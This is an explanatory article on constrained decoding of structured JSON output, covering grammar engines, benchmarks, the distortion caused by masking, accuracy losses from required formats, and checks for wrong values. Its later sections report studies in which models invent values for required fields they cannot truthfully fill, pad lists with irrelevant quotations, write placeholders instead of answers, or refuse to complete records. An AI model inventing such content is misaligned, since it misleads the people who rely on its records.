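The engine llguidance, which Microsoft Research developed for its Guidance library, does almost no work in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. If no valid output could continue with the letter "q", the engine discards every token that begins with "q" at once. According to Guidance, the full parser handles only 0.1% to 1% of token checks, and a simpler, faster component handles the rest. The llguidance documentation lists a time of about 0.05 milliseconds per token for a vocabulary of 128,000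 tokens.

Constraints can make generation faster. In five of the eight states in the stationery example, only one token is possible, so an engine can add it without running the model. Guidance does this. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token for it, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Outlines and the engine in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, took about 30.

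### The guarantee and its conditions

Alpay and Senturk (2026) state in *Attention Meets Reachability* that if an engine permits only tokens that leave the text completable at every step, and permits the end token only when the text is complete, then every output that finishes with the end token conforms to the grammar. The proof follows almost directly from these two rules and does not depend on the quality of the model. Even a model that assigned probabilities at random would produce valid records, provided that it finished them.

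The proof covers only the grammar, so the output is sure to fit the schema only if the grammar enforces everything in the schema. Many engines and services support only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's service for its Claude models, for example, does not support numeric limits such as "minimum". According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide, a request with an unsupported feature gets an error, so the full stationery schema, with its minimum quantity of 1, would fail before the model wrote anything. An engine that silently ignored the limit would be worse, because a normal-looking response could then contain a quantity of −12.

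Anthropic documents one such silent gap. If an enum contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with a capital T, and the response completes without an error. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing enum values.

Generation also has to reach the end token. A length limit could cut the short record off at `{"product":"HP-204","quantity":12`. A parser will reject this because the closing brace is missing, even though every token was permitted. If the output were just a number, truncation would be harder to notice, since "12" cut to "1" still parses. Blocking tokens does not force a model to finish. In state 6, it could keep adding digits until it reached the limit. OpenAI describes a similar failure in its older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but no particular schema. Without an explicit instruction to write JSON, the model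 may produce an endless run of spaces and line breaks, all of which JSON allows.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the model does not refuse. A model that declines a dangerous request may write an explanation in ordinary prose where the program expects a record, and Anthropic gives such refusals precedence over the schema. The response still carries the HTTP success code, so the program has to check the stop reason field to recognise the refusal. A schema with a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning can itself provoke a refusal. OpenAI reports refusals in a dedicated field.

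When all these conditions hold, measured results agree with the theory. Chavan gave five small models 14 tasks with schemas. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the model. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all of them were valid. This was an easy test, though, with only 14 schemas, all written for the purpose.

### Tests on real schemas

Geng and colleagues set a much harder test. They collected 9,558 schemas from sources including public code repositories, function definitions, server configuration files and the *Washington Post*, and left the smallest and largest out of the experiments. They ran four open-source engines with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tested OpenAI's and Google's services with those companies' own models. Each system produced one output per schema, with up to 40 seconds for compilation and another 40 for generation.

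The researchers counted the schemas that a system accepted without an error, which they call declared coverage, and those for which it then produced a valid record, which they call empirical coverage. These are the results for function definitions and for large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

| System | Functions: accepted | Functions: valid record | Large GitHub: accepted | Large GitHub: valid record |
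|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

All the systems did well on the function definitions. On the large schemas, no open-source engine produced a valid record for even half, although Guidance roughly tripled the unconstrained model's rate. Outlines failed mainly because it timed out. OpenAI's service rejected 91% of the large schemas but produced a valid record for every one it accepted, which suits a developer who would rather get an error than a record wrongly presented as valid.

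A valid record does not prove that the engine enforced the schema, since the model might have complied anyway. The researchers therefore also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid records. They fed each record to the four open-source engines token by token, to see whether the engine would have permitted it. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid record and under-constrained if it permits an invalid one. The table shows in how many of the suite's 43 categories, each covering one feature or a few related ones, a failure occurred at least once:

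| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema does not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Valid record blocked | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Invalid record permitted | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar compiled nearly every schema but permitted invalid records in 38 categories. A developer sees a compilation error immediately but notices an under-constrained engine only by validating the finished output, so a separate schema check remains worthwhile even with constrained decoding.

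Guidance did best overall, but most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, where llguidance was developed, and the Guidance project hosts the benchmark. The open-source versions tested also date from November and December 2024, so the ranking may no longer hold.

### The main services in 2026

Commercial services now support more of JSON Schema than they did in that benchmark. In late 2024 OpenAI's service could not enforce string patterns, number ranges or list lengths, and its current guide lists all three. Anthropic's service has different limits:

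| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number ranges | Supported | Not supported |
| List lengths | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| String patterns | Supported | Simple patterns |
| Recursive schemas | Supported | Not supported |
| Optional fields | None, but a field can allow the value null | Up to 24 per request |
| Other limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 180 seconds of compilation |

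The limits on size follow from how engines work. Anthropic explains that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, because the engine has to allow for records with and without it. Anthropic's Python library can adapt a schema to the service's limits and validate the response afterwards.

Compiling a complicated schema can also take a long time. AWS's guide to its Bedrock service, *Get validated JSON results from models*, says the first request with a new schema may take a few minutes. Bedrock and Anthropic keep compiled grammars for 24 hours, so later requests with the same schema are faster.

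Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that it had extended JSON Schema support to all its current Gemini models. According to its documentation, the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that this warning is too vague and that finding an acceptable schema takes trial and error. The user writes that the same schema works with OpenAI's models.

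## How constraints change the answers

An engine that enforces a schema also changes how often the model gives each valid answer. Before permitting a token, the engine checks that some valid output can still follow, but not how likely the model is to write one. It can therefore push the model into an answer that would have had almost no probability without the constraint.

### Masking one token at a time

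Suppose a model generates strings of five binary digits, all 32 with equal probability, and a grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to compare masking with a sampler that preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid strings. Such a sampler would give each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17.

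With masking, the engine allows both digits at the first step because each can begin a valid string, and the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the engine blocks every 1, so the output must be 00000. After a 1, the engine blocks nothing, and the 16 strings that start with 1 share the other half of the probability.

| String | No constraint | Masking | Model's own proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
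| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings that begin with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake happens at the first digit. Without a constraint, a string that begins with 0 turns out valid only once in 16 times, while a string that begins with 1 is always valid. The correct probability of a next token *v* after the text *x* has to take this into account:

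$$P(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, c(xv)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\, c(xw)}$$

Here *p* is the model's ordinary probability, and *c*(*xv*) is the chance that the model would end with a valid output if it continued from *xv* with no constraint. In the example, *c* is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability (1/2 × 1/16)/(1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17.

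Masking treats *c* as 1 for every permitted token. This causes no error when the output is equally likely to end validly after each permitted token, because *c* then cancels out, and little error when the model almost always follows the format. The error can be large when these chances differ a lot. In an example by Alpay and Senturk, masking gives a token a probability of 0.4, while the formula gives about 0.06 because the model hardly ever finishes validly after that token.

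To compute *c* exactly, a program would have to add up the model's probabilities for every valid continuation. For 20 more tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10¹⁰² possible continuations. The grammar determines which are valid, but their probabilities have to come from the model, and each token's probability depends on all the text before it.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from program code. A model has to complete a line that calculates the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a real function that does something else. The engine permits only functions that exist. It can't block the token "matrix", because `matrix_power` starts with it,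 and the model picks that token 60% of the time. The engine then blocks the next token, "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and most of the remaining probability goes to "power". With this blocking, the model produces `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and the correct function 20.12% of the time.

This is arguably worse than no constraint at all. An existence check would have caught `matrix_rank`, but it passes `matrix_power`.

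### Restoring the model's own proportions

Rejection sampling avoids the problem without computing *c*. The software lets the model write freely, discards any invalid output and tries again. The valid outputs it keeps have exactly the right proportions. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model produces valid output unaided. The binary strings need about two attempts each. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 outputs fitted the grammar, an average of 250 attempts per valid script.

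Their own remedy uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with one valid output and replaces it step by step. Masking produces the first output, *w*. At each step the software keeps an opening stretch of *w*, lets the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and accepts the new output *w*′ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(w')\, q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\, q(w' \mid w)}\right)$$

*P*(*w*) is the model's unconstrained probability for the whole output, and *q*(*w*′ | *w*) is the probability of proposing *w*′ when the current output is *w*. The software can calculate both. It can't calculate the total probability of all valid outputs, but that total would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

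In the simplest version, the model rewrites the whole output at every step. For the binary strings, the software always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The share of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 7% after five, close to the correct 5.9%. But each step can take as much computation as generating another output. In a small comparison by Özgü and colleagues, Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as their own method.

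Backtracking repairs a single output while the model is still writing it. Once the engine in the PyTorch example has blocked "rank", the correct probability of the earlier token "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. Li and colleagues' software therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different token, which will probably lead to `linalg.matrix_rank`. Compared with masking, this improved results by up to 39% on real code that used the TensorFlow library, but by no more than 8% on general programming problems. Going back discards work the model has already done, although going back a short distance was enough on the TensorFlow tests.

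In August 2026 Özgü and colleagues published SHIM, a correction that estimates *c* with less computation. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which are valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser's current state, which the engine already tracks. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate. On 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the results were on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than with masking. Each output took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for an older method that learns from its own failed attempts.

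The savings depend on using the same grammar many times. A service that receives a new schema with every request could hardly generate 1,000 outputs first, and if valid outputs were as rare as the SQLite scripts, those 1,000 would include about four, probably too few to learn from. In a harder test on four database queries, plain masking was still the best method for one of them. The researchers used an older model, Mistral-7B, and measured only how far the outputs were from the model's own proportions, not whether the answers were right. All these remedies reproduce the relative probabilities the model gives to valid outputs, so they don't correct the model when its most probable valid answer is wrong.

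### The argument over JSON

Since 2024 researchers have also disagreed about whether models reason less well when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of the argument with tests on five models. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B got 75% right in ordinary text but 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. On classification tasks, where the model only had to choose from a list, JSON often did no harm and sometimes helped.

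Some of the losses had causes other than the format itself. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model generates each token from the text before it, so reasons written after an answer can't improve that answer. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87% to 23% on the mathematics problems, but 60% of its JSON answers to them had parsing errors.

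In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured-generation company .txt, Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With a clearer prompt that Kurt wrote for the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 73% when only the prompt asked for JSON and 77% when software also enforced the schema. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but the objection to the prompts is sound.

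### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer who wants JSON usually does two things, asking for it in the prompt and enforcing it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, which appeared in April, measured the two separately. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and required JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each format they compared a free answer, an answer to a prompt that asked for the format, and an answer to the same prompt with the format enforced. These are the averages for the six open models, which had between 3 and 32 billion parameters:

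| Condition | Output in a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Better prompts hardly helped, and the request alone still lowered scores by 3.9 points when the prompt included both the grammar and worked examples. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already had it before any enforcement. This limits what the samplers described above could achieve on such tasks, since they can recover only the points lost to the mask.

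In October 2026 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that, under certain conditions, enforcement can't reduce accuracy at all. If *y* is a correct answer that the constraint permits, then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(y)$$

where *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t*. No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so dividing by them can't make the answer less probable. The binary strings obey this rule too. Masking leaves 10110, for instance, at 1/32, exactly its probability without a constraint. That is too low compared with 1/17, because 00000 has taken all the probability of the invalid strings, but it is no lower than before.

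The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, that the constraint permits the correct answer, and that the scorer rejects answers in invalid formats. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the scorer accepted correct answers even in invalid formats. Enforcing the constraint can lose those answers, which may explain much of the 1.6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with identical prompts. Enforcement matched or improved accuracy whenever they compared the same format with and without it. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics when reasoning inside JSON, but hardly any of its unconstrained output had parsed under the strict scoring, which rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in a formatting tag. Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly wrote valid JSON without enforcement, rose only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

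A constraint that excludes the natural answer breaks the proof's second condition, and accuracy falls. In one experiment, the prompt asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the constraint allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy dropped from 94.6% to 85.8%. Developers writing an enum should therefore use the same labels in the prompt and the schema.

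### A loss that the proof does not allow

*The Constraint Tax* (May 2026) reports much larger losses from enforcement in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted simple generated problems, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. Across 3,000 outputs in each condition, valid records rose from 61.5% to 100% with enforcement, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers without enforcement were in invalid JSON, so the share that software could use fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Valid records with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of outputs, so parsing, which had caught many failures, now caught none.

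The result of a second experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B converted 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the model was simply prompted for JSON, every entry fitted the schema and 91.5% were right. With the schema enforced, every entry still fitted, but only 48.0% were right. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes.

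By the proof above, masking with the schema alone can't have caused this. If 91.5% of the unconstrained entries were both valid and right, a mask that permitted all of them would leave them at least as probable. Either the engine blocked entries that the schema allows, perhaps by requiring particular spacing or a fixed order of fields, or something else differed between the two runs. The concentration of errors in one field also looks more like a software fault than a general loss of ability. In the same study, SmolLM2 scored differently on two serving programs. Whatever the cause, structural checks would not catch the wrong meetings, but running the same prompts with and without enforcement would reveal the problem.

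### Model strength, schema size and token limits

Recent closed models seem to lose much less than open ones. The table gives the average change from free answers on the three reasoning tasks of Lee and colleagues, in percentage points:

| Model | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (open) | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | −0.9 | −2.3 |
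| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The −15.9 for GPT-5.4 nano comes from formats other than JSON. With XML enforced, it lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With JSON enforced, it did about as well as without any format. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output only in JSON. The older GPT-5 nano had no such trouble with the same XML prompt. Since the companies don't publish their training methods, outsiders can't say why the newer closed models do better under format constraints.

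*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) reports a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 hard competition problems, the model got 88.7% right in free text and 52.5% in JSON. Fan did not enforce the format with a mask, so the whole loss came from the request. Fan's schema had nested fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a check, and the final answer, whereas the one used by Lee and colleagues had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. With a light schema, Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's tests, so the two studies don't really conflict.

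Most of Haiku's drop in accuracy came from truncated responses. With the heavy schema, 49% of its responses hit the 2,048-token limit, and when Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. But GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit, and a higher limit raised its accuracy by only about two points. Asking GPT-4o-mini for the same details in ordinary prose lowered its accuracy by 8.6 points, so the longer instructions account for less than a third of its drop.

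Fan proposes that a format does harm when a model is already near the limit of its ability. On easy school problems, no format changed any model's score significantly. According to Fan, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, likewise found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. On harder problems from a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but with 133 problems that difference could be due to chance.

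The evidence that stronger models are immune is weaker than it first appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the heavy schema, but two later reruns gave 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, which is possible but hard to check. A model's training can also matter. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, by Schall and de Melo, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only been pretrained, but frequently hurt models trained to follow instructions on text-generation tasks.

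### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a model should do better when it reasons in ordinary text and fills in the record afterwards. Fan tested this with a prompt that told the model to think first and then format, using the heavy schema and the same hard problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON throughout | Reason first, then JSON |
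|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

Haiku recovered 80% of what it had lost, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. GPT-4o did better than it had in free text, perhaps because the two-stage prompt helped more than the very short one used for free answers.

Models are less accurate when the required format leaves no room to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a function call, accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o scored 17% with a schema that had only an answer field and 59% once the schema included a field for reasoning. In a smaller experiment in *The Constraint Tax*, four small models got 26.8% right with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had room for a short rationale, and 40.7% when they reasoned freely before any constraint applied.

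Developers can separate answering from formatting in several ways. Lee and colleagues tried a second call, in which the model converts its free-form answer into the required format. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. They also tried the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Thinking raised scores by 9.2 points on average but was less reliable, significantly improving 43 combinations and worsening 11. It did not help with writing tasks. When GPT-5 nano had to write in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 4.8 points without thinking and 7.9 points with it. When a second call did the formatting, the score fell by less than 2 points in either mode.

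A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds delay. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces its end token, and the software then switches the constraint on for a short JSON answer, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. On the last-letter task, with constraints in both cases, Llama 3 8B got 2.0% right when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned first. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model, which got 88.9% inside JSON and 92.8% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

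Even when a model reasons freely, it can make a mistake when copying its result into the final record. Given the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". Requiring exactly four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". This requirement raised Llama 3 8B's score on the same task from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone had not improved it. The rule works because the number of names determines the length of the answer, but it would not catch a wrong letter.

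## Catching wrong values in valid records

Most wrong values in valid records have the right type and are in the right field. A program can catch them only by comparing them with something else, such as a limit, another field, a list of allowed values or the source.

### How often the values are wrong

The Structured Output Benchmark by Singh and colleagues, from April 2026, tests 21 models on three kinds of source. Besides 5,000 text records based on Wikipedia passages, it has 209 based on PDF pages (dense tables, old scans, small print) and 115 based on recorded meetings. The models received transcripts of the pages and meetings, so the results don't depend on how well a model reads images or recognises speech. These are the scores of the best model for each source:

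| Source | Average length | Best model | Records that fit the schema | Values exactly right | With credit for shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 919 tokens | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| PDF pages | 527 tokens | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meetings | 7,373 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

Schema compliance was near-perfect mainly on text. On the meetings it ranged from 54% to 99%.

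The scoring program splits the reference answer and the model's record into single values, each with an address such as "nationality of the first director". A value counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference value at the same address. Addresses include list positions, so adding one item at the front of a list can make every later item wrong. A record that doesn't fit the schema scores zero on all its values, as does a text record whose set of fields differs too much from the reference. If the reference has eight values, leaving out one list item is enough to make the other seven score zero.

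Some of the mismatches are harmless. The program marked "First of December" wrong because the reference had "December 1st", and rejected a correct ISBN because it lacked the prefix "ISBN:". Others are real errors, such as "American country music artist" for a musician whose nationality the source never gave. The 23.7% for meetings is probably the least reliable figure, because the reference answers include free phrases like "Write baseline for prototype", which a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word. Giving credit for shared words nearly doubles the score, but it also gives some credit to wrong answers, such as the age range "25 to 35".

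The researchers also have a commercial interest in evidence that general models get values wrong. They work at JigsawStack, which sells extraction, and use interfaze.ai email addresses. But Interfaze-Beta, a model designed for this kind of extraction, came sixth overall, behind five general models, and the data and code are public.

In a small additional test, the researchers enforced the schema on the meeting records for three models. Since invalid records score zero, dividing the overall accuracy by the share of valid records gives the approximate accuracy within valid records:

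| Model | Valid records | Values right, all records | Values right, valid records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed overall accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and nearly all of that came from records that no longer scored zero. The values inside valid records were about as often wrong as before. (A working mask can't make GPT-5.4 produce fewer valid records, so truncated responses or rejected schemas seem the likeliest cause of its drop.)

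### Wrong values and model size

Chavan asked in September 2026 whether constrained decoding, which made every record from five small models valid, also made the content right. The scores below average 14 tasks:

| Model | Content score without constraints | With XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% |
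| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |

Constraints fixed all the type errors. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", but wrote the correct numbers once the engine required a number. Constraints did not help when a model misinterpreted the task. One prompt required a web search and then an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function under every condition. The schema required at least one function call, so the record was valid.

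Chavan concludes that whether wrong values persist depends on model size, but the evidence is thin. With XGrammar, Qwen3-0.6B lost points on only one of the 14 tasks. It scored 0.2 out of 1 on the search-and-email task, which lowered its overall score by 5.7 points. The scoring also missed some bad content because it checked only that the required parameters were present. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and got full marks on the same task, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

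### Ranges and sums

The simplest check on a value is whether it falls within an expected range. If a stationer's prices have always been between £1 and £100, a program can reject a unit price of 1500, which has probably lost its decimal point. The same check would miss 16.50 in place of 15.00, because both are within the range. Narrower limits catch more errors but also flag more genuine price changes.

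Arithmetic between fields is more sensitive. Suppose an invoice has three lines and a total, and a model copies the amounts into a record:

| Line | Invoice | Record with one error | Record with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 12 × £15.00 | 180.00 | 180.00 | 180.00 |
| Envelopes, 10 × £8.00 | 80.00 | 30.00 | 40.00 |
| Folders, 20 × £2.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 80.00 |
| Stated total | 300.00 | 300.00 | 300.00 |
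| Sum of the lines | 300.00 | 250.00 | 300.00 |

In the record with one error, the lines add up to 250.00, which differs from the stated total by £50, so the program rejects the record. This check doesn't show which line is wrong, or whether the total itself was misread. Multiplying quantity by price identifies the wrong line, because 10 × 8.00 is 80.00, not 30.00.

In the record with two errors, the model has swapped the amounts for envelopes and folders. One is £40 too low and the other £40 too high, so the sum is right. A swap always leaves the sum unchanged, whereas two unrelated misreadings would rarely cancel, and models can easily swap values when the rows of a table shift in a transcript. Multiplying each quantity by its price finds the error here too. If the model had swapped the quantities and prices along with the amounts, every calculation would agree, but the record would wrongly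 show that the company bought 20 boxes of envelopes.

These checks work only if the model copies the total from the invoice. If it instead adds up the line amounts it extracted, the total will agree with them even when they are wrong. The program also has to allow for discounts, delivery charges and rounding, or it will reject correct records.

### Matching quotations against the source

A schema can require the model to support each value with a quotation, and a program can search the source for that exact text. This catches invented quotations without any knowledge of the subject. The program usually has to ignore differences in spacing and capitalization, and it will still reject a faithful paraphrase.

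But a quotation can be in the source and still be irrelevant. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) gives the example of an email with one request. The schema required at least three, and Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence that wasn't a request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". A search of the email would find all three. Across eight open models and nine sets of documents, 46.6% of the surplus entries in such lists passed a search of the source.

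### Check digits

Some identifiers include digits that a program can calculate from the rest. Payment card numbers, for example, use the Luhn algorithm. To check the short number 482133, the program starts from the right and doubles every second digit, so that 3, 2 and 4 become 6, 4 and 8, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, which gives 8 + 8 + 4 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 30. The number passes because 30 is divisible by 10. If a model misreads the 8 as a 3, the sum is 25 and the number fails.

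| Identifier | Rule | Chance that a random one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | The Luhn sum is divisible by 10 | 1 in 10 |
| ISBN-10 (older book numbers) | 10 × the first digit + 9 × the second + … + 1 × the last is divisible by 11 | 1 in 11 |
| IBAN (international bank account number) | With the first four characters moved to the end and letters turned into numbers, division by 97 leaves 1 | About 1 in 97 |

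Only one of the ten possible last digits of a card number is valid, given the digits before it. An ISBN-10 can end in any of eleven characters, since X stands for 10, and again only one is valid. An IBAN is checked by its remainder after division by 97. Only one of the 97 possible remainders is valid, and a random IBAN leaves each about equally often. Of 1,000 invented identifiers of each kind, about 100 card numbers, 91 ISBN-10s and 10 IBANs would therefore pass the check.

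Check digits were designed to catch copying errors. All three rules detect any error in one digit, and they detect every swap of two neighbouring digits except 09 and 90 in a card number. Invented numbers are more likely to pass, especially if the program asks the model again after each failure. A model that invents a new random card number each time has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of getting one through within five attempts. If a model gives a real ISBN for the wrong book, the ISBN always passes.

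### Real codes in the wrong place

Most codes have no check digit, so a program has to look them up in a list. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, offer a good measure of how far a lookup goes. They gave GPT-5 the surgeons' reports on 100 brain tumour operations and asked for the codes that German hospitals use for billing. They repeated this with different reference material:

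| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 105 |
| The official catalogue (662 pages) | 44% | 51 |
| Typical phrases with their codes | 70% | 2 |
| Rules for the most common codes | 79% | 8 |
| All three | 86% | 6 |

The hallucinated codes include nonexistent codes and real codes that the report does not support. The five tests averaged 18.8 nonexistent and 15.6 misapplied codes per 100 reports. A lookup catches only the nonexistent ones. Counting omissions and other errors, GPT-5 averaged 56 mistakes per 100 reports, so a lookup would have caught about a third of them.

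Supplying the catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. The researchers think this is because the catalogue describes the codes without explaining how to apply them. The study covers only one type of operation and one model from 2025, but misapplied codes are a problem for any lookup. They are also more dangerous than hallucinated ones, because a hospital could bill for work that nobody did.

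### Fields that have no true answer

A schema can also cause wrong values. If a field is required and the source has no answer, a model can produce a valid record only by inventing one, unless the schema allows a value such as "unknown". Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this with social media posts that showed thousands of likes but no replies. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, first in prose, then in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, and finally in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction:

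| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, since its answers were almost always honest until the format made an honest answer impossible. Haiku refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. Refusing avoids the invention but breaks the program that expects a record. The schema explains much less of the invention by the nine open models. All of them invented a reaction every time the fields were required, but they had already done so in 65% to 100% of their prose answers.

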